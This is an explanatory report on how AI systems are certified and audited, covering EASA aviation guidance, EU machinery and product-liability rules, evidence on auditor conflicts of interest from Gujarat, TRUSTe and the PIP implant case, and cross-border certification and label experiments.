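The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much of a task it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by marking the runway on a pilot's display. Level 2 systems work with a person, such as one that plans and flies a diversion while the pilot supervises. Level 3 is "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026), and would include a cargo drone that chooses its own landing site. EASA subdivides these three levels into six,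 according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*.

For levels 1 and 2, EASA's *Concept Paper* describes "learning assurance", which treats data and training with some of the rigour that older standards require for code. The developer of the runway display would first define the display's operating conditions, such as daylight, visibility above five kilometres and paved runways. It would then show that the training and test images cover combinations of these conditions, including a wet runway in low sun. After training, it would test the network again on the aircraft's computer, because compressing a network to fit a smaller processor can change its outputs.

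EASA has already applied its guidance to some certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the normal rules do not cover. It is still developing general rules and published its first proposal in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not published its responses by September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA also consulted until August on guidance for level 3.

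Industry is writing a more detailed standard for developing and approving machine learning in aircraft, which will be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It is the work of a joint committee set up in 2019 by SAE International, an American engineering association, and EUROCAE, its European partner in aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed it as under development.

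The delay is understandable, since *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. For now, AI is easiest to approve when it advises a pilot who has time to notice its mistakes. If it marks the runway in the wrong place, the error is much less dangerous on a clear day than in fog, when the pilot has no other view of the runway.

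### Machines

In July 2026 the EU changed how its AI Act applies to machines. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most of the Act no longer applies to machinery directly. Aviation already had a similar arrangement. An AI camera that monitors a press to prevent injuries, for example, is a safety component. Without this change, its maker would have had to follow both the machinery rules and the AI Act, which partly overlap.

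The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, accuracy, human oversight, quality management and incident reports, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can get a presumption of conformity by using those written for the AI Act.

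One set of rules should be simpler for the camera company. The level of protection is supposed to stay the same, but that will depend on how faithfully the Commission carries over the requirements.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also requires a notified body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves, fully or partly, through machine learning. The company trains the press camera's network before sale and then freezes it, so the company might argue that the network's behaviour no longer evolves. The risk to a worker's hand is much the same either way, since a frozen network can also miss a glove that was not in its training images.

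ISO and IEC are turning their 2024 report on functional safety into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The report only gives information, but the series will contain requirements that an assessor can check. According to BSI, it will cover the same three combinations of AI and safety functions, with details on machine learning and on how security threats can affect safety. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples, and the comment period for its draft closed on 11 April 2026.

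The camera company does not have to wait for these documents if it keeps the light curtain as the safety function and uses the AI only to slow the press early. But a light curtain stops the press when anything breaks its beams, including a door handle. Factories want the AI camera because it can tell a handle from a hand. To remove the curtain, they would have to show that the camera almost never confuses the two.

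## Who pays the auditor and who answers for a wrong certificate

An AI camera that replaces the light curtain on a press may miss a worker's hand even though an independent assessor approved it. One possible reason for the approval is that the camera's maker chose and paid the assessor. Suppose the assessor earns €20,000 a year from the maker. It may lose that income to a more lenient rival if it refuses a certificate, but it loses nothing by approving a bad camera unless someone gets hurt and a court or regulator traces the accident to the assessment.

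Some rules reduce this conflict of interest, such as the one that bars certifiers from advising their own clients on AI management, but the client still pays for the audit. Developers also hire their own auditors under the White House Accord. The best evidence on how much this conflict matters comes from factories in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who measure pollution on three visits a year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator, covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat.

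Under the existing system, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

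The researchers picked about half the factories at random and made four changes there:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

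Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated auditors' readings at factories under the old system, which showed how often those auditors had been wrong.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings within the limit when the colleges repeated them | about 56% | about 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

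The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, many false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but 59% did on the repeat visits.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new one. These firms had therefore been able to measure pollution properly all along, and the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the experiment.

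Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group strongly influenced the estimated reduction, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings.

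The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The changes probably also depend on each other, since a fixed fee is of little use if factories can still choose a lenient auditor.

### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

A certificate can also mislead because of who applies for it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. He compared the membership lists of two American seal programmes with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. It gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs the site offered to check for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the company's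 advisory board.

Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known seal programme, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The result also held among just the sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

Shopping sites with a seal can be more likely to be dishonest than sites without one. Suppose that of 1,000 sites, 900 are honest and 100 are not. Most honest sites already have a good reputation, so only 5% of them (45 sites) buy a seal. Dishonest sites have a greater need for a seal, and 10% of them (10 sites) buy one. If the seal programme checks almost nothing, 10 of the 55 sites with a seal are dishonest, or 18%, compared with under 10% of sites without one. A seal is a good sign only if honest sites are more likely to get it than dishonest ones.

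TRUSTe relied heavily on what sites said about themselves. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require a change from a member. TRUSTe replied that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification, and that all certified sites had to make changes before being certified (TRUSTe (2006)). These figures don't contradict Edelman's, because a programme can reject 12% of applicants and still have a worse membership than the web as a whole.

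A fairer objection is that a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests, because TRUSTe certified privacy practices and its seal did not restrict things SiteAdvisor measured, such as spam and spyware. But visitors tended to read the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

The privacy seal from BBBOnLine, which investigated applicants more thoroughly, did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The programme had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones. Edelman doubted that it could have expanded to many more sites.

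In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual rechecks while telling the public that it did them. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

Strict certificates can attract companies that already perform well. For example, companies that adopted the workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001 were already safer than average. An AI certificate is more likely to attract good products if bad ones have a real chance of failing the audit.

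### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for use in the body. About 300,000 women received its implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, approved the company's quality system from 1997 and the design of the implants from 2004, which allowed PIP to use the CE marking.

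TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to the medical newspaper *Le Quotidien du Médecin*. It saw its job as reviewing documents, questioning staff and following sample batches through production, and it announced its visits. *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, describes how PIP switched to the approved silicone before each visit and hid all traces of the unapproved kind.

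French inspectors found the unapproved gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Women who wanted compensation therefore turned to the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, asked the German courts for €40,000. She argued that the certifier would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

The German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court answered that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine implants or read business records. But once there was evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients,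 but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim compensation. DW wrongly reported that the Court had ruled TÜV Rheinland was not responsible.

Germany's Bundesgerichtshof rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In 2020 it considered a claim by a health insurer that had paid about €50,000 for further operations on 26 women. It ruled that patients could not rely on the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland, because PIP had signed it to gain access to the market, not to protect patients. But they could in principle sue TÜV Rheinland for breaching a law meant to protect them. The court sent the case back to a lower court in Nuremberg.

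A French court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 (Cour d'appel de Paris (2021)). An appeal court cleared the company in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In May 2023 it upheld a finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance.

The most important evidence was in PIP's purchase records. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer system but did not falsify its records of buying the approved gel. These records showed that it bought no approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. The judges agreed that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly and justified a surprise visit.

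TÜV Rheinland had argued that comparing purchases with production was complicated, because PIP used many materials and might have had old stock, and that auditors had to do it only if they already suspected a problem. This is a reasonable argument against checking every ingredient at every audit, but it is much less convincing for the product's main ingredient in a year when PIP bought none.

A second ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), shows that the inspections had found more problems than the newspaper suggested. Auditors had recorded serious and repeated problems with sterilisation and the handling of complaints, but they played these down and recommended keeping the certificate, while their relationship with PIP grew closer. The court also allowed claims by women outside the EU, because people there trust the CE marking too.

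The courts had still not settled how much TÜV Rheinland owed, or to whom. The appeal court had made it pay for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question to a court in Lyon, 13 years after the fraud was discovered.

### What carries over to AI assessors

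An AI assessor could make the same mistake as PIP's auditors. Suppose the camera company claims to have trained its network on 100,000 labelled photographs, but its invoices show that it paid to have only 20,000 labelled. Its own staff may have labelled the rest, but an assessor who sees both figures should ask for an explanation.

Much as a manufacturer can prepare for an announced visit, a developer could submit a version tuned for the test and sell a different one. This fraud is easier to detect in software than in implants because every file has a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. An assessor can record the fingerprint of the tested version and compare it with that of the version running in a customer's factory.

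A second laboratory can also repeat an AI test more exactly than an Indian engineering college could repeat a pollution reading, because a saved version of the camera's software stays the same, while emissions may change between visits. A chatbot's answers can vary, but averages over many runs of the same version should be similar.

The Schmitt judgment interpreted an old directive on medical devices, so courts may read the AI Act differently. For most high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system, so a rejected job applicant would have no certifier to sue.

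### From surveillance to insurance

Many of the tools that could hold AI companies and their assessors to account exist already, but some of them do not yet apply.

| Tool | Who sets it off | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | The certifier, on a schedule or after a complaint | Annual audits under ISO/IEC 42001 and quarterly agent tests under AIUC-1 |
| Withdrawal of a certificate | The certifier | Untested under the EU's high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 |
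| Incident reports | The developer | Compulsory for large frontier developers in California since January 2026; for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027 |
| Fines | A regulator | Possible in California; not yet under the EU's high-risk rules |
| Product liability | An injured person | American courts have heard cases; the EU's new rules are only starting |
| Public registers | The developer, certifier or regulator | China lists the chatbots whose filings it has accepted |
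| Insurance | The insured company, when it makes a claim | AIUC arranges cover for AI agents |

Withdrawing a certificate creates the same conflict of interest as issuing one, because the certifier may lose a client. Under the AI Act, a notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider fixes the problem in time. National authorities can also take the system off the market without waiting for the certifier. In the United States, companies have recalled dozens of AI medical devices.

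Incident reports and fines depend on someone noticing a failure. The developer often knows first and has the most to lose by reporting it. Regulators can also act against false claims about AI under ordinary consumer law. In 2025 the FTC required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

Product liability law lets an injured person sue without relying on a regulator. In August 2025 a jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Tesla said it would appeal.

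The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A worker injured by the press camera would have to show that the camera was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses or if the camera did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. The maker can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update.

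The directive does not list certifiers among the liable companies, so claims against them still depend on national law, as in the PIP case. It also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damaged property and lost data. An applicant who is denied a job because of a biased score would have to rely on another law.

Public registers would be more useful if they listed suspended and withdrawn certificates, with the date and reason for each. Otherwise, a buyer who finds no entry for a camera cannot tell whether its maker never applied or had its certificate withdrawn last month.

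Insurance helps most when the manufacturer has no money left. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless their government takes on the liability. But policies only pay up to a limit. If all 300,000 women with PIP implants had won the €40,000 that Schmitt sought, the total would have been €12 billion.

An insurer that pays for accidents also has a reason to want strict tests, because it loses money if the standard is too weak. A company that writes the standard and earns a commission on each policy, but doesn't pay the claims, gains from selling more of both the standard and the policies.

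### Changing who chooses and who checks

The Gujarat experiment suggests a fairly simple reform for AI. Developers would pay into a pool, and a regulator or scheme owner would use it to hire an assessor for each developer. The assessor would then have no reason to please the developer to win repeat business.

Random assignment works only if the assessors are roughly interchangeable. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join than the experiment needed, and they all measured the same pollutants. AI testers are fewer and more specialised, and Singapore's accreditation programme started with only five firms. The scheme would first have to identify the firms with the right skills for each product, then choose among them at random. For some products only one firm might qualify, and the developer would then know its assessor in advance.

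Rotation is a weaker remedy on its own. Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three years at a factory, and false reports were still common. A firm that is about to lose one client has an incentive to seem lenient to the next. Each new assessor also has to learn how a complicated system works. The United States considered compulsory rotation for company auditors in its 2002 accounting reforms but did not adopt it, although three former heads of the financial regulator supported it.

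A cheaper option is to pay the auditor in advance. Duflo and colleagues note that New York's attorney general reached an agreement in 2008 under which credit rating agencies were paid upfront for their ratings. An AI assessor paid this way would keep its fee after an unfavorable report, but the developer could still choose another firm the following year.

**Publishing the findings** would let customers and rival assessors notice suspicious results, such as a firm that passes every product. Edelman proposed requiring seal programmes to publish complaints about their members, and holding them liable for their worst mistakes if they had been negligent. Developers object that publication would reveal trade secrets. This is a good reason to withhold source code and training data, but not the number of tests, the pass mark or the score. Details of a successful attack on a chatbot are a harder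 case, because publishing them before the developer has fixed the weakness would help other attackers.

Surprise visits face opposition because of their cost. EU rules adopted after the PIP scandal require notified bodies to visit makers of higher-risk medical devices unannounced at least once every five years. *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by the German certifiers' association TÜV-Verband, warns that European Commission plans would largely abolish these visits. The association's members earn fees from the visits, but PIP's habit of switching silicone before announced visits supports its case.

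Re-tests by a regulator are probably the most useful addition, because they show whether the first assessor was right. They need not cover every product. If a regulator re-tested 20% of products at random and always recognised a false report, an assessor who falsified reports for 15 clients would have about a 96% chance of being caught at least once. If each re-test cost as much as the original test, the total cost of testing would rise by about 20%.

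Detection is less likely in a small market, where an assessor with only three clients would have about a 49% chance of being caught. To raise this to 96%, the regulator would have to re-test two-thirds of the products. It would also need its own experts, who are scarce. A regulator with as few experts as South Korea's AI Safety Institute could re-test every product that might kill someone and a random sample of the rest.

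## How developers compete on certificates across borders

Surprise visits and re-tests make it harder to get a certificate for a bad product. This affects competition, because a certificate helps a good developer only if developers of bad products struggle to get one.

### When a certificate is worth paying for

A factory cannot tell how reliable a camera is before buying it. If the factory assumes that every camera is average, it will pay an average price, and a maker that spent more on reliability may not recover the cost. Economists call this a market for lemons, after American slang for a bad used car. A certificate can help if getting one costs more for an unreliable camera than for a reliable one.

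Suppose one camera maker is reliable and another is not. Each would earn an extra €100,000 a year if buyers believed its camera was reliable. Under a strict scheme, the reliable maker passes at the first attempt and pays €50,000. The unreliable maker would have to spend €150,000, because its camera would fail several times before passing by luck.

| Thousands of euros | Reliable maker | Unreliable maker |
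|---|---|---|
| Extra income from a trusted certificate | 100 | 100 |
| Cost under a strict scheme | 50 | 150 |
| Gain under a strict scheme | 50 | −50 |
| Cost under a lax scheme | 50 | 50 |
| Gain under a lax scheme, at first | 50 | 50 |

Under the strict scheme only the reliable maker applies, so buyers can trust the certificate. Under the lax scheme both apply. Once buyers notice that half the certified cameras are unreliable, they will pay only half the premium, €50,000, which just covers the cost of the certificate. The makers gain nothing, but neither can safely stop, because buyers would assume that an uncertified camera was the unreliable one. Together the makers spend €100,000 a year on certificates, and buyers still can't tell which camera is reliable.

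A high fee does not solve this by itself. If the certificate cost everyone €90,000, both makers would still apply at first, and at €110,000 neither would. For only the reliable maker to apply, the premium has to be higher than its cost and lower than the unreliable maker's. Otherwise unreliable makers may apply too, as in Edelman's study of website seals, where an easy seal attracted more than its share of untrustworthy sites.

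Company size matters too, because the total premium grows with sales, while the cost of a certificate is mostly fixed. If the €100,000 comes from 100 cameras sold for €1,000 extra each, a reliable start-up that sells 40 would lose €10,000 by getting certified. An unreliable manufacturer that sells 200 would gain €50,000 even after paying €150,000. So the better camera can go uncertified even when the test is strict.

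Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how people choose in a simulated market of this kind. Participants did tasks such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". With no information about quality, participants used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common.

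Other participants saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, which determined how well the system would work on new cases. This partial information helped them avoid lemons, and the benefit was enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. It helped less when lemons dominated the market.

Participants who saw both scores still handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than if they had handed over all of them. The experiment supports the idea that even a limited certificate can help buyers, but its scores were always true, so it could not show what happens when the developer of a poor system can buy a good score.

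### Marks for home and marks for export

At a ceremony in Seoul on 18 March 2026, Samsung Electronics received the AI Trust Mark from Nemko, a Norwegian testing and certification company, and the AI+ mark from the Korean Standards Association. Both cover Samsung's HRM Remote Support Service, which uses AI to diagnose household appliances, detect anomalies and recommend what the owner should do.

According to Nemko Digital's *Samsung Earns Korea's First AI Trust Mark Certification* (2026), this was the two organisations' first joint certification in Korea. The announcement omits the share of faults the service diagnoses correctly, which an appliance owner would probably want to know first.

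Nemko's broader claims warrant some caution because it sells the mark and wants to expand in Asia. It says the mark supports alignment with criteria related to the EU AI Act. But the mark gives no presumption of conformity, and a service that diagnoses washing machines is probably not high-risk under the Act. Nemko Digital also claims the certification demonstrates that the Korean framework can align directly with its own. The certification shows that two certifiers could coordinate their work on one product, but it does not require European regulators or other European certifiers to accept AI+.

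Nemko also works with TTA, which runs the rival CAT scheme. 박 (2026) reported in *TTA, EU CE인증 공인시험소 지정…국내서 CRA 대응 지원* that Nemko made TTA an authorised test laboratory for CE marking in August 2026. The arrangement is for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products and applies in full from 11 December 2027. Although it is not an AI scheme, it could help some Korean AI developers, because a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The developer would need other evidence that the system was accurate or unbiased.

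Some European certifiers are selling AI product certificates while most of the EU's own standards are unfinished. TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV Austria, a software research centre and the University of Linz, told companies in September that they did not have to wait. Its press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), says its experts sit on the committees writing the standards for the AI Act. This may help TRUSTIFAI predict the requirements, but a certificate issued now could still miss any that the committees add later.

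Global developers such as Genesys often advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for their management system instead of a product mark. The certificate suits a company that sells in dozens of countries and updates its products every few weeks, since one audit cycle can support sales everywhere and a new model does not normally require a new certificate. A product mark is more useful to a manufacturer that has a stable product and is not yet known to foreign buyers. Samsung is already famous abroad, so it may have wanted the Norwegian mark more to prepare for European rules than to introduce itself to customers.

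The US government offers American developers a different kind of support. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, groups of companies can propose complete packages of American AI technology, and US officials will present those that receive a designation. An official endorsement may reassure a foreign ministry, but it is not an independent finding that the products meet a standard.

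### Which routes across borders work today?

Shared international standards currently work best across borders. Certifiers in many countries audit companies against the same standard, ISO/IEC 42001, so a buyer in India can understand a certificate from Britain. But these certificates cover management systems, and developers have no equally established international standard for certifying that an AI product works.

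Mutual recognition between accreditation bodies also works, within limits. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated runs an arrangement under which accreditors that pass peer evaluation treat work done under each other's accreditation as equally reliable. In principle, a company with a properly accredited certificate should not need a second audit abroad. But BSI holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from British, Dutch and American bodies, which suggests some customers still prefer an accreditor they know.

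This recognition covers only the assessor's competence, so it does not make a voluntary Korean mark count under European law. That would require governments to agree to accept each other's assessors. The AI Act allows assessors from outside the EU to act as notified bodies if their country has such an agreement with the EU. TTA's arrangement with Nemko is more limited, because TTA does the testing in Korea while Nemko, the European certifier, remains involved.

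Mappings between frameworks save some paperwork. A Korean company can use the TTA and NIST mapping to find which of its documents will interest an American customer, but the customer can still ask for everything again.

Trade rules are useful mainly to governments. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids product requirements that restrict trade more than necessary. Members must notify one another of many planned rules, generally base them on international standards, and accept foreign test results "whenever possible" if they trust the methods. A government can therefore object to another country's AI rule before it takes effect. A government can also depart from an international standard that does not suit its legitimate aims, and the EU could use this to defend its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001.

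The agreement fits AI awkwardly. It covers goods, but *Navigating the AI Frontier* notes that AI is also embedded in services, so an online chatbot may fall outside it. Its rules on conformity assessment suit products that do not change after laboratory testing. It also does not cover the specifications governments write for their own purchases, which give rise to much of the argument about favouritism.

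### Do national schemes favour domestic firms?

Governments can help domestic suppliers openly, by reserving a contract for them, or indirectly, through a condition that foreign firms find harder to meet.

| Place | Rule or programme | Effect on foreign firms |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Public bodies give AI products priority consideration, and should prioritise certified systems when they buy high-impact AI | Neither preference is reserved for Korean firms, but the government planned to require half the components in designated "innovative products" to be Korean |
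| European Union | High-risk systems will need a CE marking, whoever buys them | The product requirements are the same, but a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there |
| Singapore | Testing firms must commit to doing business in the country to get accreditation | The condition applies to testers, not to AI developers |
| United States | Officials promote designated American AI packages for export | Foreign developers face American rivals with official backing |

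The sharpest dispute is between the United States and South Korea. The US government's trade office sent its annual report on foreign trade barriers to Congress on 31 March (USTR, 2026). According to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026), the report included a new complaint about AI infrastructure. The complaint concerns a May 2025 tender in which the Korean science ministry accepted bids only from Korean companies to supply high-performance chips and cloud services.

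The ministry defended this as an exceptional purchase. In Asia Business Daily's opinion column *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea’s Digital Barriers* (2026), an official said that the money came from a supplementary budget and that the country urgently needed its own AI models and infrastructure for national security. The ministry wanted 10,000 advanced chips, and the budget included over 1 trillion won for the AI projects. According to the column, Amazon Web Services won a place in a separate government computing project that year, and the 2026 chip tender was open to foreign firms.

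National security is a plausible reason for reserving a one-off purchase of computing power, and WTO procurement rules allow security exceptions. It would be a weaker reason for reserving ordinary purchases, such as a chatbot that answers questions about library opening hours. The later open tender suggests that the ministry did not intend a permanent ban.

One complaint concerns Korea, where public bodies must use network equipment whose encryption the National Intelligence Service has certified. The agency certifies only the Korean algorithms ARIA and SEED, not AES, which most of the world uses. A foreign manufacturer therefore has to build a separate version for Korea. This disadvantages foreign firms even though the same rule applies to everyone.

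The second concerns the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP), which requires cloud suppliers to hold at least an intermediate certificate to sell to the public and financial sectors. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Points to Platform Law as Korea's Trade Barrier* (2026) reports that the program's conditions cover where suppliers keep data and where their staff work. BSA (2026), an American software industry group, told the US trade office in February that changes the South Korean government reportedly plans could make access even harder. BSA has an interest because it represents companies that want these contracts, but a rule on where staff work is much easier for a Korean company to meet, whatever the rule's purpose.

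These complaints matter to AI suppliers even though none is about CAT or AI+. A developer that wants to sell a chatbot to a Korean ministry may first have to move it to a cloud service with the required certificate.

Technical differences can also justify local tests. In the joint exercise by government AI institutes, the same model did much better in some languages than in others, so a good result in English is weak evidence about a chatbot in Korean. Language matters less for a system that visually inspects door handles. If a Korean buyer's handles, lighting and pass mark match those in a competent German test, repeating the test in Korea mainly adds cost.

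### Do labels change what buyers do?

Certifiers often claim that certificates help developers compete. In *From regulation to innovation*, Gervais Ducouret and Iranfar (2025) write that investors apply a "trust premium" to companies with strong governance and that public buyers demand conformity assessments upfront. They give no figures for either claim, and Iranfar works for the certifier CertX. Independent experiments have produced mixed results.

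*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed a census-matched sample of 302 people. Labels significantly increased their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially in high-stakes situations.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three later experiments in which people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to evaluate applications. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI. In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised their intention to use such systems by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised it by 2.2 points and one that listed the criteria raised it by 2.5. Both groups were recruited through social media and direct messages. The third experiment used a more representative British sample of 846 people and also covered low-stakes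 uses, such as recommending music. The label's effect there was smaller, a little over half a point, and did not depend on the stakes.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. This matters for exporters because a mark from the Korean Standards Association may increase trust in Busan but not in Madrid.

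In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) measured people's decisions as well as their attitudes. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it a financial adviser should invest. One group was given no information about the quality of its AI adviser. The second group's AI adviser had a certificate from the AI laboratory of TÜV, the German certifier known for car inspections, and the third group's came with a mathematical proof that it followed the client's preferences. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

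| Adviser | Average investment | Median investment | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | €51,673 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| AI with TÜV certificate | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.06 |
| AI with mathematical proof | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.04 |
| Certified human | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.27 |

The differences between the three AI advisers in trust and investment were small enough to be due to chance, but the certificate may still have increased investment moderately. The 95% interval for its effect, calculated from the published spread of investments, runs from roughly −€4,900 to +€10,400.

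How the certificate was described may partly explain why de Almeida and colleagues found an effect and Tausch and colleagues did not. The Portuguese researchers told participants that a panel of experts had checked the AI against criteria for trustworthiness. The German participants read that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser functioned correctly. This is true of many certificates, but saying so may remove much of their appeal. The two studies also differed in task, country and outcome, so this explanation is only a guess.

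Another possible explanation, from research reviewed in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), is that labels may work best for systems people find moderately trustworthy and make less difference for systems they already trust or firmly distrust. If so, an unknown camera maker with a decent product could gain more from a mark than Samsung would.

People may pay for a label if its guarantee is strong enough. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a privacy label on personalised AI, and users of the AI offered more on average than the label was theoretically worth to them. But the label came with a guarantee that no data would leak, which no real certifier can offer, so the bids are probably a poor guide to what people would pay for an ordinary certificate.

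These experiments tested individuals, often with imaginary products. A factory buying 30 cameras can ask for the test report and try one on its own line, so a logo may influence it less. But its purchasing manager may want a certificate to avoid blame if the cameras fail. Where a rule such as CSAP requires a certificate, the supplier needs one whether or not buyers trust it.

### The burden on small exporters

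Suppose the camera company wants to sell in three countries, each with its own scheme. Each certificate costs €50,000, of which €30,000 pays for testing. If each country requires its own tests, the total is €150,000. If all three accept one set of tests, it falls to €90,000. At a premium of €1,000 per camera, the company would need to sell 90 certified cameras to cover the cost, instead of 150. A company the size of Samsung could easily absorb the extra €60,000, but it might lead a firm with 20 employees to give up on exporting.

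Complying with EU rules adds tens of thousands of euros to the cost of each high-risk system, and small firms often lack staff who know the foreign rules. Korean companies that wanted CE certification under the Cyber Resilience Act had to deal directly with certifiers abroad, and 박 reports that this took considerable time and money. TTA's new role should reduce this burden, especially for small and medium-sized firms that cannot handle the requirements themselves. TTA and Nemko's Korean branch also plan joint seminars and advice on certification. They will need to keep the advice separate from decisions on certificates.

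A small firm can also lose customers when its rivals get certified. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, people who had seen a labelled AI system had less confidence in the competence of an unlabelled one. The researchers told participants that the second system had no label, which sellers rarely do, so the effect may be smaller in a real market. But if large companies display several marks, buyers may start to treat a missing mark as a warning, even when a product lacks one only because its maker could not afford the test.
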